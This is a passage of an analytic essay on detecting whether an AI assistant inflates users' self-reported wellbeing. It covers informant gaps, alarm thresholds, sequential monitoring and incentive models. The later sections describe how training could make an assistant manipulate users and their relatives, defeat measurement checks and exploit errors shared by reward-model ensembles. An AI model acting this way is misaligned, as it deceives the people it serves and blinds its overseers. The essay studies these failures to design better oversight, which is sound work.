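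Zhao and colleagues ran a large test of this kind, though without informants. They paid regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new conversations. Over the two weeks, the 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group and reported more in-person contact and social support. The groups did not detectably differ in emotional state or wider wellbeing. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

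Participants reported less loneliness when they lost access to ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had been making them underreport their loneliness, reported loneliness should have risen, so the fall is some evidence against that effect. But 84 per cent of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the result is weak evidence about people who rely on an assistant for company. The trial also excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, which probably removed some of the most dependent users.

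Some participants described how the change came about. About 8 per cent of the comments from the 14-day group mentioned asking other people for help instead of an AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. Another 42 per cent described little or no change in their social lives. The researchers didn't ask the people participants said they had turned to, who could have confirmed those accounts.

All participants knew how long they had to go without AI, so their hopes for the break could have influenced their answers, as with the unblinded parents in the ADHD trials. The effect on loneliness was a third of the size the researchers had designed the trial to detect. Before the end, 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out, against 14 per cent of the 14-day group, who stood to earn a bonus of $80 instead of $5.71. Reweighting the answers to allow for the dropouts changed the estimates little.

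A company could avoid the problem of hopes by replacing the assistant instead of removing it. With users' advance consent, it would switch them from the version trained on wellbeing reports to one trained without those reports, and it wouldn't tell them when.

The trial also includes a small comparison between self-reports and records of the same behaviour. Two weeks after the ban, the 14-day group said they were spending less time on AI than the one-day group, by 0.43 standard deviations. The ChatGPT usage records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference. But the standard error in these records was about four times the estimated difference in time, so they were too noisy to show whether people had overstated how much they had changed. The records also covered only ChatGPT, and people may have cut down on other assistants.

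### Favourable ratings or inflated wellbeing reports

In these trials, warmth and flattery improved people's opinion of the assistant but not their reports about their own lives. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions of GPT-4o, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. They were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

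*Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, analyses 36,027 messages from 52 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, who took part in a 21-day trial that Guingrich and Graziano (2025) describe in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. Participants' answers about how much they liked the chatbot did not correlate with their answers about their wellbeing. With 52 people, the analysis could easily have missed a modest correlation, but it gives no support to using either answer in place of the other. The thesis also found that some signs of distress in users' messages were associated with how much they liked Replika, while a largely different set was associated with declining self-esteem and social health. Counting every sign of distress in a chat log would therefore mix the two sets.

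Reports about life do sometimes improve. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) found that people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion, about as much as after talking to another person, and that a companion reduced loneliness over a week. People reported more benefit than they had expected, so they were probably not just reporting what they had hoped for, and the relief may well have been real. But this result most needs an outside measure, because a companion that makes people feel heard might change how they answer questions about loneliness without giving them more people they can turn to.

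Evidence over longer periods is less encouraging and also weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. Participants also chose how much to use the service, so those whose lives were getting worse may have turned to it more.

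Attachment to an assistant can grow without any change in its design. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (*Tailored to you*, 2026) had 992 people talk with a model about relationships on five consecutive days. Repeated use increased how close they felt to the model more than personalised replies did. If attachment rises after a company releases a new version, the cause might be familiarity alone, which is another reason to keep a comparison group.

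Self-reported wellbeing can stay the same even when wellbeing falls, because in the equation S = λW + m, inflation can cancel out the loss. If λ is 0.6 and a warm model lowered its users' wellbeing by 0.10 standard deviations, inflation of 0.06 would leave their self-reports unchanged. Informants' answers could have revealed such a loss. But loss and inflation are unlikely to cancel out in several trials, so the assistants more likely had little average effect on wellbeing over a few weeks.

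These trials don't show what an assistant would do if training rewarded it for higher wellbeing reports. Kirk and colleagues set the warmth of their models by hand, and Ibrahim and colleagues wrote instructions to make theirs flatter people. Neither method rewarded the model for learning what makes someone choose 8 instead of 6 on a questionnaire.

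## Setting an alarm threshold for a service with a million users

Suppose a company rewards its assistant for higher wellbeing reports, and the assistant has a million users. Each user rates their own life, and one informant rates it independently. The company has to decide how large a gap between the two ratings should set off an alarm.

To work out what an alarm would catch, we assume that both reports are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 unit and correlate at 0.42, the average in earlier research on wellbeing. The gap between them then has a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.42)), or about 1.08. We also assume that the assistant has inflated the self-reports of 2 per cent of users by one unit each and has not affected anyone else's. In the experiments with simulated users, a model learned to manipulate a susceptible 2 per cent, but nobody knows the real share.

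### Flagging single users

Even without manipulation, about 18 per cent of users would rate their lives at least one unit higher than their informant does, and about 3 per cent at least two units higher. If manipulation inflated users' self-ratings by one unit, about 18 per cent of those users would have a gap of at least two units, instead of 3 per cent.

| Alarm sounds at a gap of | Inflated users flagged (of 20,000) | Other users flagged (of 980,000) | Share of flags that are right |
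|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 10,000 | 173,000 | 5% |
| 2 units | 3,500 | 31,000 | 10% |
| 3 units | 600 | 2,600 | 19% |

With the alarm threshold at two units, nine in ten flags are wrong, and the company still misses more than 16,000 users whose self-reported wellbeing is inflated. With a higher threshold, each flag is more likely to be correct, but the company detects very few of the users with inflated reports.

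Nora's 8 is one unit above her sister's 6, because a unit is 2 points on their scale. For a user with a gap of d, the odds of inflation are

(0.02 ÷ 0.98) × exp((d − 0.5) ÷ 1.16)

For Nora this gives a probability of about 3 per cent, up from 2 per cent before anyone asked her sister. Even a gap of exactly two units would raise it only to 7 per cent.

The share of flags that are right depends more on how common inflation is than on the quality of the outside evidence. Even with an unlimited number of independent informants for each user, only one flag in six would be right at a threshold that wrongly flagged the same 31,000 people. With only one informant per user and a threshold of two units, 38 per cent of flags would be right if the assistant had inflated 10 per cent of self-reports instead of 2.

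The counts in the table also depend on the assumption that users' answers follow a bell curve even at its far end, which may be false. A company could avoid that assumption by counting how many users pass each threshold in a randomly assigned group whose assistant had no such reward.

### Comparing two versions

Most of the noise in individual gaps disappears from an average over many users. To compare the average gap under two randomly assigned versions of the assistant, the company needs this many users in each group:

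n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.16 ÷ d²

Here d is the difference in average gap the company wants to detect. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For an average inflation of 0.2 units, n is about 455. Comparing self-reports alone would take about 390 users per group, but could not distinguish inflation from a real improvement in wellbeing.

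If the assistant inflates only 2 per cent of self-reports by one unit, the average rises by 0.02 units. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a difference of 0.02 instead of 0.2 takes a hundred times as many users, about 45,500 per group. A company with a million users has enough, but it also needs an informant for each user in the sample.

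Calculating the gap separately for vulnerable groups can reduce this number. If all the inflated users belong to a tenth of the population, such as people who were lonely before they started, the average shift within that tenth is 0.2, so 455 lonely users per version are enough.

If the company doesn't know who is vulnerable, it can count gaps above two units instead. This is a poor way to detect a small shift that affects everyone, because finding an inflation of 0.2 units takes about 2,400 users per group. But if the assistant inflates 2 per cent of self-reports by two units each, counting large gaps takes about 6,300 users per group, while comparing averages takes 11,400. Because the company won't know the pattern in advance, it should plan both tests and set a stricter threshold for each.

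### Objections to subtracting one report from another

Psychologists have criticised difference scores for decades. A common complaint is that they are unreliable, meaning that much of the variation in them is random error. Edwards (2001), in *Ten Difference Score Myths*, explains that when two measures are positively correlated, their difference is usually less reliable than either one. If each report has a reliability of 0.80, for example, the gap has a reliability of

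(0.80 − 0.42) ÷ (1 − 0.42) = 0.66

Subtraction removes what the reports share, including most of the information about wellbeing, and keeps the errors in both.

Others think the complaint is overstated. Williams and Zimmerman, in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, argue that it rests on misleading assumptions about the values that go into such formulas. *Review of issues about classical change scores* (2018) traces the bad reputation of change scores to a confusion between change within each person and differences between people in how much they change. If an assistant inflated every user's self-report by exactly 0.2, no measure could reliably rank users by the inflation, because it would be the same for all of them. Yet 455 users per group would be enough to detect it. Low reliability is therefore only a minor problem when judging a version of the assistant, though it is a serious one when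 judging a single user such as Nora.

For Edwards, unreliability isn't even the main fault. Researchers often use a gap to predict something else, which forces the two reports to have equal and opposite effects. *Adolescent Loneliness and Social Skills*, which compared teenagers' ratings of their own social skills with their peers' ratings, avoided this by using polynomial regression. With S for the self-report, O for the outside report and Z for the outcome, such as later loneliness, the equation is

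Z = b₀ + b₁S + b₂O + b₃S² + b₄SO + b₅O²

A simple gap is the special case in which b₁ = −b₂ and the last three coefficients are zero, so a company can test whether it fits the data. It often doesn't fit. *Discrepancies Between Perceptions of the Parent–Adolescent Relationship and Early Adolescent Depressive Symptoms* cites tests by Laird and De Los Reyes in which the conditions for using a difference score were never fully met. A company that wants to know whether a wide gap predicts depression a year later should therefore use the full equation.

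In a test for manipulation, though, the gap is the outcome, so it is enough to give the version's effect on self-reports, its effect on informants' reports, and the difference between the two effects. Predicting self-reports from informants' reports and the version, then calling whatever the version adds inflation, would be a mistake. Suppose a version improves wellbeing by 0.3 standard deviations and does not inflate self-reports. Both reports rise by about 0.19, but the regression predicts that self-reports will rise by only 0.42 times as much as informants' reports, or about 0.08. An analyst would then wrongly count the remaining 0.11 as inflation.

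Edwards also warns against two alternatives to subtraction. One is to sort people into overestimators, underestimators and accurate raters. With cut-offs half a standard deviation either side of the mean, this loses as much statistical power as discarding 28 per cent of the sample. The other is to ask for the difference directly, for instance by asking Nora's sister whether Nora's life is as good as Nora says. In a study of 13 features of people's jobs, workers rated how much of each feature they had, how much they wanted, and how far apart the two were. For the typical feature, the first two ratings explained only 28 per cent of the variation in the third, which suggests that people asked for a difference do something other than subtract.

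### Following one user over time

Nora's gap in March could serve as a baseline for her gap in June. If ρ is the correlation between the gap at one reading and the gap at the next, the change has a standard deviation of

1.08 × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

This is smaller than 1.08 only if ρ is above 0.5. Below that, subtracting the March gap adds more noise than it removes, so the June gap alone is a better measure of inflation.

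Whether ρ reaches 0.5 depends on how consistently people answer. If nobody's wellbeing changes, and the self-report and the informant report each correlate at r with the same person's earlier answer, then ρ is (r − 0.42) ÷ 0.58, so r has to be above 0.71. A single life-satisfaction question falls short. In the survey that asked it twice within an hour, the answers correlated at only 0.62, which makes ρ about 0.34. A longer questionnaire, or answers averaged over several days, might raise r to 0.83 and ρ to 0.71. A threshold that wrongly flagged 31,000 people would then correctly flag about 5,200 inflated users instead of 3,500, so one flag in seven would be right.

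A comparison between versions can use the March gaps without this risk. If the company uses regression to adjust each user's June gap for their March gap, the number of users it needs is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two gaps. This reduces the number from 455 per group to about 400 if ρ is 0.34 and about 230 if it is 0.71.

Clinicians face a similar problem when they want to know whether one patient has changed. Many use the reliable change index, which Jacobson and Truax popularised. It divides the difference between two scores by the difference one would expect from measurement error:

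(second score − first score) ÷ (standard deviation × √(2 × (1 − reliability)))

By convention, an index above 1.96 counts as reliable change. Nora's self-report rose by one standard deviation, so her index is 1.15 if the reliability is 0.62 and 1.71 if it is 0.83. Both are too low for a clinician to rule out that she simply answered differently on the day. Even an index above 1.96 would show only a change in her answer, which may not reflect a change in her life.

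The index can also give more false alarms than it should. Ferrer-Urbina, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of false positive and false negative rates of two indices*, cite simulations with normally distributed scores in which it wrongly indicated change in 5 to 34 per cent of cases, when the expected rate was about 5 per cent. They blame this partly on how researchers estimate reliability. Many use the consistency of answers within one questionnaire, which is usually higher than the consistency between occasions, so they underestimate the expected error.

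Hageman and Arrindell's alternative method had acceptable false positive rates in simulations by Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues. It moves each person's change towards the group's average change, and moves it further when individual changes are less reliable. But when a company checks its own assistant, the group average may itself be inflated, and the method would then add some of that inflation to every user's estimate.

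### Checking every week

A company would not want to wait for the end of a trial to learn that its assistant was manipulating people. But if it repeats an ordinary significance test as data arrive and stops at the first significant result, each check increases the risk of a false alarm. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) notes that this risk approaches 100 per cent if the checking never ends.

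Statisticians have developed tests that allow for repeated checking. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) defines p-values that stay valid whenever someone decides to stop and look. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) compared such a test with an ordinary one in a simulation with no real effects, checking after every 10 respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th. The ordinary test gave far too many false positives, while the anytime-valid test kept the false positive rate below 5 per cent. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a form of the method that Adobe built into its commercial service for comparing versions of websites.

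For a problem that might begin at any time, such as after an update, an older method called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum) is a natural choice. Each week the company computes z, the difference in average gap between the two versions divided by its standard error. It then updates a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + z − k)

The alarm sounds when the total passes a limit h. Small excesses add up over the weeks, while the floor at zero prevents a long good period from hiding a recent bad one. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best k is half the shift one wants to detect.

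With 58 new users per version each week, an average inflation of 0.2 equals one standard error. For k = 0.5 and h = 5, the software company SigmaXL reports that detecting a shift of that size takes about 10 readings on average, and that false alarms are on average more than 430 readings apart. The company running the service would therefore notice the inflation after about ten weeks and 600 users per version, and would have a false alarm less than once every eight years on average. To detect an average inflation of 0.02 equally quickly, it would need 5,800 new users per version each week.

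False alarms multiply again if the company keeps a separate chart for every country, age group and update. England's health regulator had this problem with a system that could scan around 200,000 CUSUM charts of deaths, for about 1,200 patient groups in each of 160 hospital trusts (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012, *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*). Avoiding every false alarm would have made the system useless, so the aim was to keep false alarms below 10 per cent of all alarms. In practice this meant sounding the alarm only for results that would occur about once in 1,000 times under normal conditions, and the system produced about 30 alerts a quarter.

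The same 1-in-1,000 threshold would work badly for individual users. In the example, it would flag about 300 users with inflated self-reports and 980 others, so about three quarters of the flags would be wrong. A threshold that works for one set of charts can fail for another where real problems are rarer or smaller.

Smit and Snippe (2023), in *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, tested similar charts on 41 individuals who were coming off antidepressants and rated their restlessness five times a day for four months. Each person's first 28 days served as their baseline. The charts signalled a rise in 15 of the 22 people whose depression returned, often more than a month before the relapse, and in 5 of the 19 who stayed well. About five false alarms were to be expected, because Smit and Snippe had set the charts to give one every 318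 days on average, which over three months affects roughly a quarter of people.

Three quarters of the alarms in that study were right, partly because more than half of the participants relapsed. If a chart for detecting inflated self-reports were equally accurate, but only 2 per cent of users gave inflated reports, one alarm in 20 would be right.

Using phone data would spare people the daily questions, but so far the warnings have been weaker. In *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis*, Guth, Bittendorf and colleagues (2026) applied control charts to 10,213 days of movement data from 28 patients. No single measure, such as the number of different places visited, both detected at least 70 per cent of episodes and correctly identified at least 70 per cent of the time without one.

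### Missing informants and dropout

The sample sizes above count only users with both a self-report and an informant report. If 28 per cent of users answer a follow-up, as in Anthropic's survey, and informants answer for 60 per cent of those, the company must invite about 2,700 users per version to get 455 complete pairs.

Inviting more people doesn't help if the missing people differ from the rest. Suppose neither version inflates the gap, but 10 per cent of users quit the new one, and their gaps are on average one unit lower than everyone's. The average gap among those who stay rises by 0.11, more than half of the 0.2 the company is looking for. A larger sample would make this false result look more certain. Besides recording who drops out, the company should therefore check whether those people had unusual gaps in March and calculate how different their gaps would have to be to explain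 the result.

People without informants are harder to allow for, because they have no March gap. If 80 per cent of ordinary users can name an informant but only 40 per cent of inflated users can, inflated users make up 1 per cent of the complete pairs instead of 2 per cent. Detecting the shift in the average then takes about 180,000 users per version, four times as many as before. Recording a missing informant as "no gap" would dilute the result further.

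Monitoring individuals over time loses even more people. Smit and Snippe's study began with 69 participants and left out 28, some because they gave too few answers, even though it paid those who completed at least 80 per cent of the questionnaires. Nora's sister would probably tire of weekly questions sooner than Nora would.

### Acting on an alarm

At a threshold of two units, acting on every flag makes sense only if the benefit to one user whose answers were inflated exceeds the total harm to nine users whose answers were not. Spending an hour reviewing each flagged user's conversations would take one person about 20 years of full-time work, and would mean reading the private conversations of 31,000 people whose answers were not inflated. If Nora is one of those people, telling her that her happiness may not be real could do lasting harm.

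A false alarm about a version does much less harm. The company might delay an update for a few weeks while staff review its training and read conversations from users who have agreed to this. Missing a real problem could leave 20,000 people with inflated reports of their wellbeing. The company may therefore want more than an 80 per cent chance of detecting a problem, even if that means more false alarms.

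Hospital alerts give some idea of what such investigations find. In *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (2018), Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues examined 154 alerts that the English regulator had asked trusts to investigate. In 69 per cent of cases the trusts found care that could be improved, and in 25 per cent they thought failings might have affected patients. In 13 per cent they found nothing to improve or only an unusual mix of patients. But the trusts were reviewing their own care, and almost any hospital might find something to improve if it looked.

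Random checks can show how much an alarm adds. Under an earlier English scheme that Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe, inspectors visited the trusts that looked riskiest on paper and a random sample of the others. Inspectors found that a trust had failed a standard it claimed to meet in 26 per cent of checks at the risky trusts and 13 per cent at the randomly chosen ones. The data had helped identify trusts with more failures, but a company that investigated only flagged versions would not learn how often the others had the same fault.

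The alert letters typically went out 15 weeks after deaths crossed the threshold, and reviews of patients' notes took about a year. A company that replaces its assistant every few months would have to finish its investigation much sooner, or it would be studying a version that nobody used any more.

Treating an alarm as proof of wrongdoing can implicate innocent people. After the conviction of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who had murdered over 200 patients, researchers tested whether monitoring patients' death rates could have caught him earlier. It could have, but it also flagged doctors whose patients died more often for other reasons, such as living in care homes. Spiegelhalter and colleagues conclude that an alarm should first prompt a person to look more closely.

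A gap can be grounds for investigating a version of the assistant, and even for pausing it in the meantime, but not for concluding that the assistant has manipulated Nora. Individual gaps are still useful during an investigation, because inflation is about five times as common among users with gaps above two units as among users in general. If those users have consented, investigators could read their conversations first, alongside a random sample for comparison.

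## Whether an optimiser could move every channel together

A company that measures the gap may be tempted to train its assistant to keep it small. An optimiser is a training process, or the system it produces, that searches for whatever raises a given score. If a small gap raises the score, the optimiser can shrink the gap by inflating self-reports less or by inflating the outside measures to match.

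### A penalty on the gap

Suppose an assistant can inflate its users' self-reports by s and the outside measures of their wellbeing by o, both in standard deviations. Its reward rises by s, but inflation also has costs, such as lower scores for accuracy elsewhere in its training. The costs are s²/2 for the self-reports and 2o² for the outside measures, which are harder to influence because the assistant talks to Nora and not to her sister. Leaving real improvements aside for now, the reward is

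s − s²/2 − 2o²

This is highest when s = 1 and o = 0. Inflating the outside measures would add nothing to it, so the gap is a full standard deviation and easy to detect.

Now the company subtracts a penalty of p(s − o)², where p is the weight it gives to the gap. Setting the derivatives with respect to s and o to zero gives the new best values:

s = (2 + p) ÷ (2 + 5p)

o = p ÷ (2 + 5p)

The last column of the table applies the earlier sample-size formula to a comparison with a version that inflates nothing.

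| Weight of the penalty (p) | Inflation of self-reports | Inflation of outside measures | Gap | Users per version needed to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 18 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 650 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 12,300 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | No number is enough |

The penalty cuts the inflation of self-reports by up to four fifths, but it shrinks the gap much faster. When p rises from 2 to 10, inflation falls by 31 per cent and the gap by 77 per cent. With an unlimited penalty, the gap vanishes while a fifth of the original inflation remains, and the outside measures that could have revealed it are wrong by the same amount. Rewarding a small gap therefore ruins the gap as a check on inflation, and it gives the assistant a reason to influence users' relatives, which it didn't have before.

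More outside measures help if the assistant has to influence each one separately. With k measures that each take the same effort to influence, the inflation that remains under an unlimited penalty is 1 ÷ (1 + 4k), or about 0.08 for three. But if one cheerful story from Nora reaches her sister, a colleague and an old friend, the assistant makes that effort only once, and the figure stays at 0.20, the same as for one measure.

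The costs are invented, and they are set close to zero for a slight influence on the outside measures. If each unit of inflation in the outside measures carried an additional flat cost of 1 or more, both kinds of inflation would shrink towards zero as the penalty grew.

### Pay for workers with several tasks

Employers had a version of this problem long before AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how to pay someone who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores in basic skills, and who may then spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. If we ignore the worker's dislike of risk, the best bonus for each unit of measured work is

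B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes harder as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much harder it becomes as the worker does more of the measured one. Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If C₁₂/C₂₂ is a half, the best bonus is 0.5. If the tasks compete completely, the ratio is 1 and the best bonus is zero. If effort on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should exceed 1.

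Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the same reasoning to home renovation. If the work is worthless without care that the owner can't measure, the best contract pays a fixed sum, with no bonus for finishing on time.

For an assistant, the measured task is raising users' wellbeing reports and the unmeasured one is improving their lives. Leaving the reports out of the reward is the equivalent of paying a fixed wage. The assistant then has no reason to inflate them, so the gap between reported and externally measured wellbeing can still reveal manipulation. But the company gives up a direct incentive to improve lives, and has to hope that the rest of the training produces good advice. Similarly, an employer paying a fixed wage in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model relies on workers doing some work without a bonus because they enjoy it up to a point.

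A weak reward may sometimes be better than none. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that when a worker can manipulate the measure, the best incentive balances the extra genuine work against the waste from manipulation. They also find that employers should restrict a worker's outside activities most tightly when performance in the main job is hard to measure. A company could likewise forbid its assistant from discussing the wellbeing questions or coaching users on what to tell their families. If the company could enforce these rules, they might impose the flat cost that removes inflation in the model.

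### Judges that make the same mistakes

AI researchers have tried to protect training by combining the scores of several reward models into an ensemble, in the hope that an optimiser can't exploit flaws in all of them. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues built ensembles from five small language models trained from scratch with different random seeds. The summary that the ensemble picked from several candidates beat an ordinary summary 90 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for a single reward model's pick.

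During reinforcement learning, the model then learned to exploit errors that the reward models shared. In a test of helpful dialogue, lists appeared in about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the original data. After training with the ensemble, about half of the model's answers contained them. In another test, summaries doubled in length. In a third, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. The ensemble didn't prevent any of this because all its reward models gave higher scores to outputs with these changes.

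Eisenstein and colleagues also compared two judges of the trained models. One was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble, and the other, a version of Google's PaLM 2, was not. The PaLM 2 judge detected more cases in which further training made the replies worse. A held-out measure can therefore miss inflation if it has too much in common with the measure used in the reward. A second questionnaire that Nora fills in herself would have this weakness.

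Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that disagreement between judges can't reveal an error that all of them share. They write each score as the true quality of a reply plus the judge's error. Adding any amount to the quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged, so it's impossible to tell from the scores alone how much is quality and how much is shared error. When Nora, her sister and her colleague all raise their ratings of Nora's life from 6 to 8, her life may have improved by 2 points, or all three may have become 2 points too generous.

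Extra judges add little when their errors overlap, as with informants from one family. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Shared errors also inflate the winning score more when an optimiser searches more replies, though the effect grows slowly. When it picks the highest-scoring of K replies, the upper limit on this inflation grows with √(log K), so searching 1,000 replies instead of 10 raises the limit by a factor of 1.7.

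Ensembles still help somewhat. On school mathematics problems, five judges together picked a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than one judge did on average. But they succeeded on only 10 per cent of the problems, while 37 per cent had a correct answer among the 32 candidates. For models that fill in missing parts of images, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) reports that averaging several reward models gave the best results and resisted exploitation, probably because each reward model had its own biases about brightness, composition and colour.

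The closest parallel to a gap penalty is an experiment by Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Reward models often favour long replies, so the researchers penalised a small language model for length during training. Its replies became shorter, but it also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither happened when they trained it without the penalty. The model's score on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so anyone who checked only reply length and that score would have thought the penalty had worked.

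Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of replies can't show whether a penalty has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if researchers know the true quality of every reply. Researchers can find out by tracking several features of what the retrained model produces. None of the 30 published methods that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with this evidence. A company that adds a gap penalty would therefore have to study people who use the retrained assistant and track things the penalty doesn't cover, such as what those people tell their families.

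### Cases in which every measurement is wrong

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes four sets of test cases that include what it calls fake positives, in which every measurement is favourable but the desired outcome is absent. In one example, a program should add two numbers but doubles the first instead. It passes both tests, because 1 + 1 is 2 and 2 + 2 is 4. In another, a program loses a diamond from a vault and alters the vault so that checks for shine, hardness and name still indicate a diamond. A third set contains stories about an AI that forges a bank's website when it can't make the profit its owners want.

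The detectors learned from simple cases with trustworthy measurements and harder cases in which any measurement might be false, with no labels showing which were fake. With the vault, four methods clearly beat simple baselines, although the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a detector trained on the right answers. With the stories, the best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect. With the programs that had to pass tests, no method beat the baselines. Roger and colleagues used fixed examples and didn't train any system to evade the detectors, so an optimiser that benefited from evasion would probably be harder to catch.

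One of the more successful detection methods used cases in which the measurements disagreed, because these may contain evidence of failed tampering. If an assistant convinces Nora that her life is wonderful but doesn't convince her sister, their conflicting answers could help a detector recognise the same influence in conversations with users whose sisters were persuaded. But Roger and colleagues warn that a system with an incentive to leave no evidence may produce few such cases. A gap penalty creates that incentive, so it could leave a detector with too few examples to learn from.

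Researchers have since made progress on the related problem of detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model and that a particular input triggers. The method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) detects backdoors in language models with a score of at least 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Manipulation that develops during training may be harder to separate from normal behaviour, because flattery and encouragement resemble ordinary help.

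Consistent tampering is also hard to detect in physical sensors. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) tested methods for detecting false data from urban pedestrian sensors. Detectors that relied only on statistical irregularities did much worse when the false readings were consistent with one another. Every method was also late to detect a bias that grew over 30 days, because the bias in any one hour was smaller than the normal variation. The paper's own detector adds physical constraints on how pedestrians move, but no comparable constraint connects Nora's sleep with her sister's opinion.

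### How relatives and behaviour could follow the self-report

The outside measures could move with the self-reports even if no person or system planned it. Suppose two versions of an assistant both inflate self-reports by 0.3, but users of the second also tell their families how well they are doing, which raises informants' ratings by 0.2. With a penalty of 2 times the squared gap between self-reports and informants' ratings, the first version loses 0.18 in reward and the second loses 0.02. Training would favour the second version, even though it wasn't designed to influence families.

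Nora's sister may also use the same assistant. If it tells both of them that hardly anyone over thirty has close friends, both may stop treating Nora's loneliness as a problem when they rate her wellbeing. A randomised trial can account for this if the company assigns people individually. The sister is then equally likely to have either version, whichever one Nora has, so informants' own use of the assistant biases their ratings equally in both groups. This protection fails if the company assigns whole households or cities, and it ends when everyone gets the new version.

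Behavioural markers can improve because users act as if they were well. An assistant might urge Nora to walk 8,000 steps a day, put her phone away at night and look cheerful at dinner. Her step count, phone records and sister's opinion of how she is doing would all improve. But walking and sleeping more may do her good, so an investigator can't dismiss every improvement the assistant encouraged. The forced cheerfulness more clearly inflates her sister's opinion.

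Secrecy can keep the measures level while a person gets worse. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities* describes a survey of 1,055 people that included a standard questionnaire on delusional thinking. People with higher scores were more likely to hide from family and therapists how much they used AI (correlation 0.42) and to seek AI's support for beliefs that people around them had dismissed (0.37).

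These correlations can't show whether AI contributed to anyone's delusions, and many people with high scores may be hiding nothing. But if a user in decline and relatives who know nothing about his conversations all keep rating his life at 6, the gap between their ratings stays at zero. Relatives do notice some cases. According to CIP, 13.7 per cent of respondents had seen AI distort a close friend's or partner's sense of reality.

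### Defences and their limits

In the penalty model, a held-out measure stays accurate because the optimiser gains nothing by inflating it, just as Texas teachers had little to gain from preparing pupils for NAEP. Even with an unlimited penalty, self-reports would exceed the held-out measure by 0.20, and 455 users per version would be enough to detect that gap.

Holding out a measure works only if influence on the penalised measures doesn't spread to it. If the penalty uses the sister's rating and the company holds out the colleague's, Nora can tell them both the same story. Recordings of her sleep would be a better choice. Afrin and Shihab likewise recommend outside checks that work by different mechanisms. But such checks may reflect different standards of what is good. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, scores from two held-out judges from different model families correlated at 0.42 on mathematics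 problems and at −0.21 on open-ended questions. Judging wellbeing is more like judging answers to the open-ended questions.

A held-out measure also becomes less reliable if the company uses it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions all inflate self-reports by 0.2, and the company tests each on 455 users and releases the one with the smallest gap. Its measured gap would average about 0.11 by luck alone. Retesting the chosen version on new users would correct for luck, but it wouldn't help if that version had the smallest gap because it was the best at influencing informants.

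Varying the questions, informants and dates makes it harder for training to exploit the quirks of any one measure. Asking people again a year later allows time for temporary enthusiasm to fade. But neither would reveal a lasting change in the standards by which Nora and her friends judge her life. Blinding informants is also limited, because what Nora tells them can still bias their ratings.

Withdrawing the assistant is a weaker test if it has inflated every channel, because all of them may then fall, as they would if it had really been helping. The months after withdrawal could provide better evidence, since a new friend or a better sleep routine should outlast the assistant, while cheerfulness that depended on nightly encouragement should fade. But if the assistant lowered the user's standards, they could also stay low after it is gone, which would look like lasting help.

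### When real help costs less than inflation

It may be easier for an optimiser to help people than to mislead everyone who knows them. If a user makes a close friend, her own rating of her wellbeing and her sister's rating of it can both rise without the assistant having to manipulate either one. To fake an improvement, the assistant would have to distort each measure, and a failed attempt may leave evidence.

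To add this to the model, let real help raise both the self-reports and the outside measures by h, with ch²/2 subtracted from the reward for the effort, where c is how many times more effort it takes to raise self-reports by a given amount through help than through inflation. Help doesn't change the gap, so the penalty doesn't affect h, and the reward is highest when h = 1 ÷ c.

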